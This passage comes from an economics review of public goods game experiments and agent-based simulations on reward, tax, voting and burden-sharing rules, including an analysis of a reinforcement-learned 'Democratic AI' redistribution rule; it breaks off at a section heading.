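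| Galbraith mechanism | 1.6 | 55% | 68% | 46% | 45% |
| Galbraith mechanism | 1.2 | 39% | 25% | 42% | 39% |

The mechanism raised contributions at every value of R, though at R = 1.2 the effect was weak, and it was not always significant when Falvey and colleagues analysed the two levels of inequality separately. Each combination of rule, R and inequality had only three or four independent sessions, so the smaller differences in the table are uncertain, but the gap between equal sharing and the mechanism at R = 2.2 is too large to be in doubt.

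Letting members decide who received the money made groups more efficient without making them less equal. Under high inequality with R at 2.2, poor, middle and rich players earned an average of 14.2, 15.5 and 16.9 units a round with this mechanism. Judging by their contributions, players in the equal-sharing groups earned about 5.1, 9.9 and 15.2, so every type earned more with the mechanism and the poor gained most. The Gini coefficient was significantly lower with the mechanism than with equal sharing, except when R was 1.2.

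Most of this equalisation came from the larger fund, because the mechanism led the rich to put their money into it. Players' allocations moved only a little extra money to the poor. If the same fund had been split equally, the three types would have earned about 13.9, 15.4 and 17.3, almost what they earned under the mechanism.

### Whom the players rewarded

The allocations mixed both ideas of fairness, with more weight on shares. The mixture depended on the allocator's own endowment. In a statistical model of the allocations, the weights were:

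| Allocator | Weight on amounts given | Weight on shares of endowment given |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| Middle | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Rich | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Players tended to prefer the standard that would favour someone in their position, even though they could not gain from it and might be in a different position in the next round.

Poor allocators gave the rich little credit for contributions that were large in units but small as a share of endowment. As a result, the poor earned the most by contributing everything at every value of R, but the rich earned the most that way only when R was 1.8 or higher. At R = 1.2, the rich generally did best by contributing nothing, and under low inequality they contributed only 6 percent of their endowments in the last round.

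When inequality was high and R was 1.8, rich players contributed 45 percent of their endowments over the ten rounds, although contributing everything would have earned them more on average. Falvey and colleagues point out that inequality aversion cannot explain this, because larger contributions by the rich made earnings more equal. They suggest that rich players may have feared getting too little back, or disliked losing their lead.

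### Rewards paid from a tax

The Galbraith mechanism lets members decide how to distribute the whole fund. A group can instead keep equal sharing and let members decide how to distribute a smaller sum.

In earlier experiments, players could reward one another out of their own earnings. When the recipient got only one unit for each unit the giver paid, contributions still declined. People prefer that others pay for rewards, so rewarding is itself open to free riding. The same problem arises in the evolutionary model in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, where players can benefit from a common reward fund without paying into it.

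Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Endogenous rewards promote cooperation*, funded rewards with a tax, so players could not choose whether to pay for them. Groups of four played the standard game with 20 units each and m = 0.4. The experimenters then took 20 percent of each player's earnings, including income from the fund. Each player received 30 points to distribute among the other three, and each point was worth 1/120 of the tax revenue. Players could not keep points, so rewarding others cost them nothing beyond the tax they had already paid.

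The tax is too low to make selfish players contribute everything. If all four give 20 units and receive equal rewards, each ends with 32. If one player gives nothing while the others still give 20, she earns 44 before the tax and keeps 35.2 after it, even if nobody sends her a point.

The same comparison gives the most that selfish players could contribute in a single round. If everyone gives x and gets back the tax she paid, each has 20 + 0.6x. A player who gives nothing and receives no points has (1 − t)(20 + 1.2x). Giving x is therefore an equilibrium only if

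x ≤ 20t/[0.6(1 − 2t)]

At a 20 percent tax, contributions can reach at most 11.1 units. Full contribution becomes possible at a tax of about 27 percent, far below the 80 percent needed when the revenue is shared equally, because free riders can lose their whole tax payment. But the incentive depends on how members assign the points. Selfish players give nothing if members ignore contributions, but give about 7.2 units each in equilibrium if members assign points in proportion to contributions.

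### What the rewards achieved

Sixty-four students at Beijing Normal University played 20 rounds in fixed groups. Eight groups had rewards in the last ten rounds, and eight had them in the first ten. The table shows average contributions out of 20, with reward rounds in bold.

| Groups | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 6–10 | Rounds 11–15 | Rounds 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards in the last ten rounds | 10.9 | 7.6 | **14.7** | **14.1** |
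| Rewards in the first ten rounds | **10.0** | **11.5** | 9.1 | 4.0 |

Both sets of groups contributed significantly more with rewards than without. With rewards, the groups that had them second contributed about 70 percent, while the groups that had them first averaged 54 percent, which is within the limit for selfish players. Yang and colleagues give only the 70 percent figure when describing the level reached. That figure may be higher partly because contributions often jump after a restart, or because those groups had already seen cooperation decline without rewards.

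The first ten rounds avoid this problem because neither set of groups had played before. The groups with rewards started slightly lower, but by rounds 6 to 10 they gave about 4 units more than the groups without rewards. Their contributions rose over time, except in the last round, while those in the other groups fell. The evidence that rewards can stop the decline is therefore stronger than the evidence that they raise contributions to 70 percent.

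Players gave the highest contributor about 15 of their 30 points, the next about 10 and the lowest about 5. Both high and low contributors did this. Yang and colleagues estimated that each unit a player contributed above the others' average earned back about 0.7 units at the reward stage.

Players who gave 15 units or more earned significantly less than their group's average without rewards, but only slightly, and not significantly, less with them. All players had the same endowment, so the experiment does not show whether members would reward a poor player for giving a large share of a small income.

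### Collusion, retaliation and what members can see

Members can also use an allocation that costs them nothing to do each other favours. Suppose that in the earlier group of three, with 20 units each and R = 1.6, everyone contributes fully and two members secretly agree to allocate everything to each other. Those two receive 48 units each and the third gets nothing. If the third member had kept her money, she would have had 20 units and the other two would have earned 32 each, the same as when everyone contributes and allocates honestly. The two therefore gain from their pact only while the third keeps contributing, and the pact may lead her to stop.

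Falvey and colleagues kept players anonymous and changed the groups every round, which prevented players from forming lasting pacts. They acknowledge that members of a real team know one another, stay together and may allocate money according to their relationships. A member who expects a favour in return is no longer indifferent about whom she pays. Yang and colleagues kept the same groups for 20 rounds, and high contributors still received most of the points. But their players were also anonymous, and only a fifth of earnings depended on how members allocated the points.

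Retaliation was hard for the same reasons. In the Galbraith experiment, players saw one another's allocations at the end of each round, but then moved to new groups. In a lasting team, a member who received little could retaliate against the others at the next division without losing anything. The money would still go to someone else in the group, whereas costly punishment destroys it.

Both rules also fail if members cannot see who contributed. Under the Galbraith mechanism, the employer needs to know only the size of the fund, but members must know what each person gave and, to judge shares, what each could have given. The tax-funded rule also requires someone to observe and tax everyone's full earnings. If that person also knows the endowments, she can work out the contributions and pay the rewards herself.

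Giving members control does not always work better. In *Reward, Punishment and Children's Cooperation Preference*, a field experiment with over 1,600 students aged 7 to 17, rewards and punishments imposed from outside were more effective than those from within the group.

### Simulated players who copy their neighbours

Some researchers study these rules with simulated populations instead of people. The simulated players follow fixed strategies, such as always contributing, and sometimes copy a neighbour's strategy, so strategies that earn more tend to spread. The players do not calculate what is best for them or judge what is fair.

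In *Effects of income redistribution on the evolution of cooperation* (Pei, Wang and Du, 2016), 10,000 players occupy the points of a square grid. Each belongs to five overlapping groups of five, one centred on herself and one on each of her four neighbours. A player contributes either one unit to each group's fund or nothing. After every round, player x looks at one random neighbour, y, and copies y's strategy with probability

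1/(1 + exp[(π_x − π_y)/z])

where π is total earnings from all five groups and z sets how much chance matters. With z = 0.5, as in the model, a player copies a neighbour who earned one unit more 88 percent of the time, and one who earned one unit less 12 percent of the time.

Pei and colleagues added a flat tax in two ways. A local tax takes a share of what players earn in each group and divides it equally within that group. Cooperation spreads more easily as the local tax rises, and when the tax is near 100 percent, everyone can end up contributing even if m is only 0.35. A global tax takes a share of each player's total earnings and divides the revenue among all 10,000 players. For intermediate values of m, a higher global tax reduces cooperation, slowly at first and then sharply.

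Local and global taxes have different effects because of the copying rule. Free riders earn more than contributors in the same group, but groups with many contributors earn more than groups with few. A local tax shrinks the earnings gap within groups but not the gap between them, so players increasingly copy members of successful groups. A global tax shrinks both gaps by the same proportion, so a 50 percent tax has the same effect on copying as doubling z. The global tax therefore makes players copy more randomly, and successful clusters of contributors stop spreading.

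People who calculate their own gains would behave differently from imitators. When m is above 1, a selfish player gains from contributing, with or without a global tax. Yet cooperation falls sharply under a high global tax at values of m up to about 1.1. Imitators can stop contributing even when it is profitable, because the free rider next to them earns more.

### A tax that pays for punishment

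*Supporting punishment via taxation in a structured population* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2023) uses a similar grid and copying rule, with less randomness (z = 0.1). Players either contribute or don't, and either punish or don't, which gives four strategies. Punishers bear a fixed cost and fine every other group member who does not contribute. Everyone in the group pays a fixed tax, which the punishers divide among themselves.

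Lee and colleagues ran the model for 14,641 combinations of R, tax, fine and punishment cost. When the tax exceeds the cost of punishing, contributors who punish can take over the population almost regardless of R, because each punisher receives at least one tax payment, which more than covers that cost. Each receives exactly one payment if all five members punish, and more if fewer do.

Punishers in the model bear the cost of punishing even when there is nobody left to fine, so each of them earns R − 1 minus that cost per group. A population of contributors who did not punish would earn more, but free riders could invade it.

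When punishing costs much more than the tax provides, punishers often disappear. Free riders then take over at low values of R, while contributors survive alongside them in clusters at high values. At intermediate values, the size of the fine can affect which strategies survive. With R at 3.6, a punishment cost of 1 and a tax of 0.3, only free riders survive if the fine is below 0.27. Above that level, contributors, punishing contributors and free riders coexist, and at still higher fines the free riders die out.

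With a tax of 0.2 and a fine of 0.9, lowering R first eliminates cooperation and then, unexpectedly, brings it back at still lower values. Free riders displace contributors, contributors, who avoid the cost of punishment, displace punishing contributors, and punishing contributors displace free riders by fining them. This cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, prevents any one strategy from taking over the grid.

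### From simulations to people

These models can show how a tax might affect the spread of strategies, but their thresholds don't predict how a laboratory group will behave. Pei and colleagues ran 10,000 generations or more before measuring cooperation, while most experiments last between 10 and 20 rounds. Their simulated players give either one unit or nothing, and learn only by comparing their earnings with a neighbour's. Participants in experiments can give any amount, form expectations about others and respond to how much others gave.

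Dong, Zhang and Tao (2016), in *The dynamics of human behavior in the public goods game*, studied public goods games where an institution rewards or punishes players. Models of selfish or evolving players correctly predicted which incentives would work best, but people did not generally play the strategies in those models. Self-interest and the behaviour of others were enough to explain how contributions changed, and on average people did not react to the rewards and punishments they received.

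Yang and colleagues therefore simulated tax-funded rewards with a rule closer to conditional cooperation. Each player's next contribution is a multiple of her last one, adjusted up if she earned more than the others and down if she earned less. In the standard game, free riders earn more, so the adjustment moves each player's contribution towards what the others gave. Rewards reduce the earnings gap, so generous players have less reason to cut back. For many mixtures of cooperative, conforming and selfish players, simulated contributions rose with rewards and fell without them. The researchers chose the simulations' values from the behaviour of the same 64 students, so the simulations offer a possible explanation of the experiment's results but do not test it on new groups.

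## Choosing the rule by vote

Under the Galbraith mechanism, members divide the money by a procedure that someone else has chosen, but groups can also choose the rule itself. Players in earlier experiments voted on tax rates and on how much of the fund should be divided according to contributions, and they mostly voted in their own interests. Such votes do not guarantee that a group will adopt a rule that helps it. A helpful rule might work better if members vote for it than if it is imposed from outside, because they have agreed to it. Economists call this possible advantage an endogeneity premium.

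### Why simple comparisons mislead

Groups that choose a rule differ from groups that reject it. Suppose half of all people are cooperative and always give 80 percent of their endowment, while the rest always give 20 percent. Groups of three vote by majority on a rule that has no effect, and only the cooperative people support it. Half of the groups adopt the rule. In those groups, three-quarters of members are cooperative, so the average contribution is 65 percent, compared with 35 percent in the groups that reject the rule.

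Randomly chosen groups would give 50 percent if an experimenter imposed the same rule on them. Comparing 65 with 35 percent makes a rule that has no effect look effective, and comparing 65 with 50 percent makes it look as if voting improved the rule. Both differences arise only because the people who vote for the rule differ from those who vote against it.

Assigning a rule at random removes this sorting, as it did for tax rates, but does not show whether choosing the rule matters. To test that, experimenters can compare all the groups that could vote, including those that rejected the rule, with groups that could not. In the example, both sets of groups give 50 percent. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman used a more precise method in 2010, in which everyone votes and a computer then decides at random whether the votes count. Experimenters can then compare people who voted the same way and face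 the same rule, but differ in whether their group chose it.

### Three ways to share a burden

Members may agree on how much the group should contribute but disagree about each member's share. A burden-sharing rule fixes how much each member must give towards a total T. Suppose three players have 20, 30 and 40 units, so the group's endowment E is 90, and m is 0.6. If they want to contribute 60 units in total, three common ideas of fairness divide the total differently.

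| Rule | Player i gives | Players with 20, 30 and 40 give | They earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal contributions | T/n | 20, 20, 20 | 36, 46, 56 |
| Proportional to endowment | e_iT/E | 13.3, 20, 26.7 | 42.7, 46, 49.3 |
| Equal payoffs | e_i − (E − T)/n | 10, 20, 30 | 46, 46, 46 |

The group earns 138 units under each rule. Equal contributions preserve the initial gap of 20 units between rich and poor, proportional contributions cut it to about 7, and the last rule removes it. The middle player again earns the same under every rule.

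The formulas need adjusting when the total is very low or very high. Under equal contributions, the poor player runs out of money when the total passes 60, and the others make up the rest. Under equal payoffs, the poor player gives nothing if the total is 30 or less, and the rule cannot fully equalise earnings. If the total is 90, everyone gives everything under all three rules and earns 54.

### The smallest proposal binds everyone

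The group also has to choose the total. *Voting for burden sharing rules in public goods games* (Gallier, Kesternich and Sturm, 2017) uses a procedure in which each player proposes a total and the smallest proposal takes effect, so nobody has to accept a larger total than they proposed. The burden-sharing rule then determines each player's minimum contribution. Players may give more but not less, as with the compulsory minimums of Keser and colleagues.

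This changes the incentive to free ride, because a player who lowers the binding total also lowers what the others give. Under proportional contributions, the rich player saves only 40/90 of a unit, or 0.44, for each unit she takes off the total, but she loses 0.6 from the fund. She therefore does best to propose the full 90 units, as does every player whose share of the group's endowment is below m.

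Under equal contributions, the rich player prefers a total of 80, because she would have to contribute every unit beyond that herself. At that total she earns 58 units, 4 more than when everyone contributes everything, so a selfish rich player has a reason to vote for this rule.

Equal payoffs are risky for her. She pays for the first 10 units alone and half of the next 20, so any total between zero and 37.5 leaves her with less than her original 40. If she expects someone else to propose a low total, she does better to propose zero. If she expects the others to propose 90, she should also propose 90 and earn 54.

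### Rules imposed by the experimenter

In *The impact of burden sharing rules on the voluntary provision of public goods*, Kesternich, Lange and Sturm (2014) first tested the procedure in groups of four. Each player had an endowment of 20 units, but for each unit in the fund, two players received 0.7 and the other two received 0.3.

If this group contributes 40 units in equal parts, the players who benefit more earn 38 each and the others earn 22. To equalise earnings at 30, those who benefit more must contribute 18 units each and the others only 2. Despite this unequal split, both kinds of player earned more under the equal-payoff rule than under any other rule tested, mainly because those who benefited more contributed much more. All the rules led to higher earnings than voluntary contributions did.

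Kesternich and colleagues also let each type of player set its own minimum contribution. Those who benefited less gave about as much as under the equal-payoff rule, but those who benefited more gave less, so their willingness to give seems to have depended on an agreement that included everyone.

Imposed rules achieved less when endowments were unequal and randomly assigned. The gains over voluntary giving were larger when players had earned their endowments, but mainly because those groups contributed less voluntarily.

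### Can unequal players agree?

Gallier and colleagues assigned 363 students in Magdeburg to three-player groups like the one described above, which stayed the same for ten paid rounds. In 61 groups, the experimenters imposed one of the three burden-sharing rules or ordinary voluntary contributions. The other 60 groups had up to three chances to agree on a burden-sharing rule, by majority or unanimous vote. Groups that failed to agree played without one.

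Under majority voting, 28 of 29 groups agreed on a rule, but three people choosing at random among three options would reach a majority within three attempts 99 percent of the time. Unanimous voting is a better test of whether players can compromise. Under that rule, 18 of 31 groups (58 percent) agreed, about twice the 30 percent expected from random votes.

Players with smaller endowments voted more often for equal payoffs, which received 71 percent of poor players' votes, 46 percent of middle players' votes and 20 percent of rich players' votes. Half of the rich players' votes were for equal contributions. When agreement had to be unanimous, the share of rich players voting for equal contributions fell from 61 percent in the first attempt to 24 percent in the third, when 57 percent voted for proportional contributions. Some poor players also switched from equal payoffs to this compromise.

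Equal payoffs were still the most common choice, with 28 groups, followed by proportional contributions with 13 and equal contributions with 5.

| Rule in force | Imposed: share contributed | Imposed: poor and rich earn | Voting: number of groups | Voting: share contributed | Voting: poor and rich earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 38.3, 50.0 | 14 | 27% | 27.9, 47.2 |
| Equal contributions | 71% | 41.4, 53.2 | 5 | 68% | 40.9, 52.7 |
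| Proportional | 81% | 47.2, 51.6 | 13 | 75% | 45.2, 50.8 |
| Equal payoffs | 72% | 45.0, 49.2 | 28 | 88% | 50.3, 51.5 |
| All voting groups | — | — | 60 | 69% | 43.2, 50.5 |

Gallier and colleagues report earnings of 32.3 for poor players with no rule from the start, but those players' average contributions imply earnings of 38.3, the figure shown here.

Among the imposed rules, proportional contributions raised group earnings most. The evidence that the other two rules raised earnings was weaker. Equal contributions left the earnings gap between rich and poor at about 12 units, the same as with no rule, while proportional contributions and the third rule reduced it to between 4 and 5.

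None of the rules led to full contribution, partly because one cautious player can limit the whole group's contribution. Under imposed equal payoffs, the average proposal was between 73 and 78 units for each type of player, but the average binding total was 61. The rich player made the lowest proposals on average.

### Did the vote itself help?

Groups that voted for equal payoffs contributed 88 percent, while groups with the same rule imposed contributed 72 percent. Groups that failed to agree contributed 27 percent, less than half as much as groups that never had a vote. Both differences are significant, but one would also expect them if cooperative groups were more likely to agree.

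The average for all voting groups avoids this problem. These groups contributed 69 percent. If the experimenters had imposed the same mixture of outcomes, with 14 of the 60 groups playing without a rule, 28 under equal payoffs and so on, the average would have been about 70 percent at the contribution rates seen in the imposed groups. The higher contributions in groups that agreed on equal payoffs were offset by the lower contributions in groups that failed to agree, so the experiment gives no sign that choosing the rule raised contributions overall.

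Voting could still have encouraged some groups and discouraged others by about the same amount. Gallier and colleagues favour the explanation that choosing a rule has some effect of its own. They argue that sorting should be weak in groups that agreed on equal payoffs at the first attempt, yet members of these groups earned 50.4 units on average, compared with 47.2 when the rule was imposed. Strong sorting seems just as likely, because groups that agree immediately on an equal division may contain unusually cooperative people. Gallier and colleagues accept that sorting may explain the low contributions after a failed vote.

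Voting groups earned an average of 46.6 units per player, compared with 44.0 for groups that had no rule and had to rely on voluntary contributions from the start. This difference was not significant over all ten rounds, but it was in the last five, when voting groups averaged 46.9 units and the others 41.8.

The voting method may matter more than having a vote at all. Assuming each outcome was worth the same under both methods, players earned about 49 units under majority voting and 44 under unanimity. The unanimity figure is no higher than the one for groups without a vote, because so many groups failed to agree. Unanimity protects each member from a bad rule, but in this experiment anyone could already block a large contribution through the smallest-proposal procedure.

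### Voting for a tax on work

In *Disincentives from Redistribution* (2019; journal version 2021), Sausgruber, Sonntag and Tyran used a work task instead of a public goods game to study how redistribution affects earning. The only common fund was the tax revenue.

In Copenhagen, 240 students worked in groups of three. In each of two 20-minute phases, they earned 1 point for every sum they solved, and the sums grew longer. At any moment they could stop for good and earn 1 point every 15 seconds instead. A student who cared only about money would stop once a sum took more than 15 seconds.

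In the second phase, some groups paid a 60 percent tax on income from work and shared the revenue equally. A worker got back a third of her own tax, so she kept 0.6 points per sum and should have stopped once a sum took more than 9 seconds. For 60 students, a random draw decided whether the tax applied. The other 180 decided by majority vote, and 21 of their 60 groups adopted the tax.

| How the group got its rule | Change in sums solved with the tax | Change without the tax | Effect of the tax |
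|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −25.4 | +9.1 | −34.5 |
| Vote | −11.0 | +1.5 | −12.5 |

Output fell by about a third under the imposed tax and by 12 percent under the chosen tax. The chosen tax also raised 12 percent more revenue at the same rate. Under the imposed tax, even the least productive workers had about 20 percent less income from work after redistribution, because the group earned so much less. Their income was almost unchanged under the chosen tax. These figures leave out what people earned by stopping early, so they overstate the loss in total income.

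About a third of the difference between the effects of the imposed tax and the voted tax comes from the untaxed groups, whose output rose more after a random draw than after a vote. Among taxed groups, output fell by 25 sums after a random draw and by 11 after a vote. Only nine groups faced the imposed tax, so the size of voting's advantage is uncertain.

Differences in how people voted explain little of the gap between taxed and untaxed voting groups. Sausgruber and colleagues measured how long people kept working after it stopped paying. This time rose by 43 seconds per screen of three sums among people who voted for the tax and got it, and by 32 seconds among those who voted against it and got it anyway. It hardly changed among people in untaxed groups, however they had voted. Using a method adapted from Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, the researchers attribute only 2 percent of the gap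 to the different mix of voters.

The same figures also allow a rough comparison of chosen and imposed taxes, which that calculation does not make. Supporters of the tax made up 68 percent of people in the groups that adopted it and 43 percent of all voters. If those groups had contained only 43 percent supporters, their average increase would have been about 37 seconds instead of 39. Under the imposed tax, it was about 17 seconds. However, the experimenters did not ask people under the imposed tax how they would have voted. Supporters and opponents may also have differed in ways that a yes-or-no vote does not show.

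Sausgruber and colleagues suggest that people found a tax more legitimate when a majority had supported it. This explanation remains a guess, since they did not measure legitimacy directly. They found no evidence for several other explanations, including inequality aversion and conditional cooperation based on how much people expected others to produce.

Voting does not always have this effect. An earlier version of *Voting for Burden Sharing Rules in Public Goods Games* (2014), by Gallier and colleagues, describes an experiment in China in which players cooperated less under a sanction they had chosen than under the same sanction when it was imposed. The researchers who ran the experiment attributed the result to different norms about obeying authority.

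### Voting to fine free riders

A group may care how inequality arose when it chooses a rule. Chaudhuri, Claessens and colleagues (2025), in *Luck or merit?*, tested this online with 380 people in Britain. Each group of four had two poor players with 20 units and two rich players with 80, and m was 0.5. Some participants received their endowments by chance and others by their performance in a coding task. A third set knew only that the two methods were equally likely.

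In 41 of the 95 groups, players voted before each of ten rounds on a fine of 0, 30, 60 or 80 percent of what each player kept. If they adopted a fine, everyone paid a fee of 4 units. The experimenters did not return the money from the fines, so the rule worked like a fully wasted tax on kept money. The 30 percent rate was not deterrent, but the 60 and 80 percent rates were, because they exceeded 1 − m, or 50 percent.

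Poor players have much more to gain from a deterrent fine than rich players do. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 96 units after the fee, which is 76 more than a poor player has when nobody contributes, but only 16 more than a rich player has. Without a fine, a rich player can also earn 96 by keeping everything while the others contribute a total of 32 units.

| Source of endowments | Average fine poor players voted for | Average fine rich players voted for | Rounds with a deterrent fine | Poor players contributed | Rich players contributed |
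|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 42% | 25% | 29% | 71% | 62% |
| Merit | 39% | 28% | 31% | 82% | 62% |
| Uncertain | 34% | 29% | 29% | 84% | 65% |

Poor players voted for significantly higher fines than rich players only when endowments came from luck. Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that the poor are more tolerant of inequality based on merit and choose deterrent punishment only when inequality is due to luck.

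The results do not support such a sharp contrast. Groups adopted deterrent fines in about 30 percent of rounds whatever the source of their endowments. Poor players voted for almost the same average fine under luck as under merit. Chaudhuri and colleagues also tested whether the difference between poor and rich voters changed with the source and found no significant change. The luck treatment had 17 groups and the others had only 12 each, which made it easier for a difference to reach significance under luck.

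The evidence that the source of endowments affected contributions is stronger. In rounds with no fine or a 30 percent fine, poor players gave 62 percent of their endowments when these came from luck, 78 percent when they came from merit, and 82 percent when the source was uncertain. The figure for luck is significantly lower than each of the other two. In the 54 groups without votes or fines, however, poor players gave about 70 percent under all three conditions, so luck alone did not make them less generous.

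Deterrent fines would have helped the poor in every treatment. In rounds with an 80 percent fine, poor players earned about 82 units and rich players about 84. In rounds with no fine, poor players in the voting groups earned 56 to 59 units and rich players 91 to 96. Some of this difference may be due to sorting, because the groups in Chaudhuri and colleagues' experiment chose their own fines. But the incentive is strong enough that the fines probably caused at least part of it.

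Poor players also could have secured deterrent fines more often. Any rate with two votes could win, and a random draw settled ties. If both poor players had always voted for 80 percent, that rate would have won in at least half of the rounds on average. Many instead voted for no fine, perhaps because the fee was certain and took a fifth of their endowment, while the benefit depended on how others would respond.

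### What earned endowments change

Other experiments also give mixed evidence on how much the source of an endowment matters. Malthouse and co-workers found that being rich or poor affected what people considered a fair contribution more than whether wealth came from merit or luck. The source of wealth had little effect overall and mattered most when it was uncertain. Poor players gave larger shares than rich ones, which increased inequality, especially in groups that provided the public good.

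Earned endowments may have a clearer effect on what groups enforce. In a game with diminishing returns from the fund, two players had 70 units, two had 30, and everyone could pay to punish individual members. When rich players gave less than half of their endowment, they lost about 1 unit to punishment for every unit of shortfall if they were rich by chance, but only about half a unit if they had earned their position. The punishment of poor players did not differ significantly between the two conditions. A group that is more lenient toward earned wealth lets its richest members contribute less without a vote to change the rules.

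## A redistribution rule designed by machine learning to win votes

In the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the rules that members could vote on. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, instead had a computer program search for the rule that would win the most votes. The study used small neural networks built for this one game.

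### The game and its three reference rules

Four players receive coins in every round and can contribute any whole number of them to a fund with R = 1.6. One player always receives 10 coins, and the other three each receive the same amount, either 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 depending on the group. A "referee" then divides the whole fund among the players but cannot redistribute the coins they kept.

Two of the reference rules are equal sharing and fully proportional sharing. The third, endowment-relative sharing, divides the fund according to the share of their endowment that players gave. If ρ_i = c_i/e_i and P is the sum of these shares over the group, player i receives

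RCρ_i/P

Someone who gives 2 coins out of 2 therefore gets back as much as someone who gives 10 out of 10. Koster and colleagues call this rule "liberal egalitarian", after the view that people are responsible for their choices but not for their starting advantages.

The table shows what the rich player and each poor player earn if the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4 and the three poor players contribute everything.

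| Rich player gives | Equal sharing | Proportional sharing | Endowment-relative sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 and 8.8 | 16 and 6.4 | 8.8 and 8.8 |
| 5 | 11.8 and 6.8 | 13 and 6.4 | 8.9 and 7.8 |
| 0 | 14.8 and 4.8 | 10 and 6.4 | 10 and 6.4 |

Endowment-relative sharing cuts the rich player's gain from free riding from 6 coins to 1.2, but she still does best by keeping everything. Full contribution can hold only if nobody has more than a fraction m of the group's money, here 40 percent. The same condition applies when members allocate by share under the Galbraith mechanism. The rich player holds 62.5 percent of the coins when the others have 2 each, 45 percent when they have 4, and 36 percent when they have 6. A selfish rich player would therefore contribute only when the others have at least 6 coins each.

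### How people responded to the reference rules

Experiment 1 measured contributions under the three rules among 756 players. The poorer players had 2, 4 or 10 coins. Nobody told the players how the referees would divide the fund, so they had to work it out over ten rounds.

Contributions fell under equal sharing and rose under proportional sharing. Under endowment-relative sharing, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute, but the richest player's contributions stayed flat when the others had 2 or 4 coins. Rich players gave more under this rule when their partners were better off, but their partners' endowments made no difference under equal sharing. Koster and colleagues conclude that inequality reduced productivity. The rich may also have noticed that contributing was not profitable for a selfish player in either of the unequal groups.

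Equal sharing always came first, in a practice block, and the researchers did not balance the order of the other rules, so experience with the game could explain part of the contrast. However, they report a nearly identical pattern in their second experiment, which balanced the order of the two rules that each group compared.

### Designing a rule for votes

The researchers first recorded people playing under many different rules and endowments. This training data covered 4,809 blocks of ten rounds, according to the preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022).

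They then trained neural networks to imitate the players. Each network received everyone's endowments, contributions and payouts, kept a memory of earlier rounds, and predicted what one player would contribute next. The simulated players also needed a way to vote. In pilot games, people's votes had depended most on what they received from the fund relative to their endowment. A simulated player therefore chose rule A over rule B with probability

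1/(1 + exp[−1.4(Y_A − Y_B)])

where Y is the player's total payout over ten rounds divided by her endowment per round. If rule A pays 4 coins more over the ten rounds, a player with an endowment of 2 votes for it 94 percent of the time, and a player with 10 only 64 percent of the time. A coin paid to a poor player thus won more votes than a coin paid to a rich one, in addition to the poor having three votes out of four. The formula also ignores the coins that players keep.

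The researchers then looked for a strong opponent by holding simulated elections between every pair of rules in a family that included the three reference rules and mixtures of them. Endowment-relative sharing won narrowly, with 53.3 percent of the votes against proportional sharing and 50.6 percent against an even mixture of the two rules.

A second network then designed the new rule by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to obtain more of a reward, in this case votes. In each round, the network received the four endowments and contributions and set the fraction of the fund that each player would receive. The simulated players played ten rounds under this rule and ten under endowment-relative sharing, then voted for one of the two. The program then changed the network slightly in the direction that would have won more votes, and repeated this process 10,000 times.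 The researchers gave the network no memory, which made the finished rule simpler to describe.

Finally, the researchers froze the rule and tested it on new people. They could use the new data to improve the simulated players, and they went through this cycle more than once.

In the tests, groups played ten rounds under equal sharing, then ten under each of two unnamed referees, and then voted between the referees. Each referee's chance of running four more rounds equalled its share of the group's votes, so players had the same reason to vote honestly as in Cartwright and colleagues' tax votes.

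### How the rule did in the elections

The learned rule won 66.2 percent of the votes against equal sharing, 60.8 percent against proportional sharing and 54.5 percent against endowment-relative sharing. The results for each set of endowments are in the preprint.

| Endowments | Votes against equal sharing | Votes against proportional sharing | Votes against endowment-relative sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
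| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 56.8% | 62.2% | 43.5% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 70.3% | 66.7% | 51.8% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 62.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 68.8% | 57.5% | 51.1% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 70.7% | 59.8% | 64.5% |

The learned rule's wins over equal and proportional sharing are convincing because it won at every level of inequality. Its win over endowment-relative sharing is much weaker than it looks from the overall figure. Koster and colleagues report 951 votes out of 1,744, but the votes in the separate settings add up to 1,768, which would make the share 53.8 percent.

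The learned rule's largest margin comes from groups with equal endowments, where endowment-relative sharing and proportional sharing are the same rule because everyone's contribution is measured against the same 10 coins. Without those groups, the learned rule won 711 of 1,396 votes (50.9 percent), which is practically a tie with a rule that can be written in one line.

Koster and colleagues grouped the settings differently and found a significant advantage for the learned rule (54.5 percent) when the poorer players had 6 or 8 coins, but no reliable difference (47.4 percent) when they had 2 or 4. They tested only whether the learned rule did better than its rival, so they could not establish that it did worse. With endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2, it may well have been less popular.

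People mostly voted for the referee who paid them more. Payout relative to endowment was the only measure that predicted votes in the matchups with every rival. In a questionnaire after the vote, the best predictor of a person's choice was which referee they said would make them individually better off, though views about fairness and cooperation also mattered.

### What the learned rule does

The learned rule broadly shares out the public fund according to the fraction of their endowment that players contribute, but it gives almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half. It therefore compensates players who start with less and penalizes free riding.

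The penalty can leave a player who contributes some of her coins with less than if she had contributed none. Suppose all four players have 10 coins and three of them give everything. Under proportional sharing, the fourth earns 10 by giving nothing, 13 by giving 5 and 16 by giving 10. If the fund returned nothing for a contribution of 5, she would earn only 5 by giving that amount, compared with 10 by giving nothing. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by largely the same team, suggests that the rule over-rewarded generous players in equal groups so that people would learn faster that contributing pays.

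When inequality is high, a threshold cannot give the rich player a reason to contribute. With endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, she gets 8.8 coins if everyone contributes fully and the fund is divided equally, but she can always keep her 10. To make contributing worthwhile, the referee would have to give her more than an equal share, which leaves less for the other three players, who can outvote her. This may be why the learned rule gained so little over endowment-relative sharing in the most unequal groups.

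### Why training on selfish players failed

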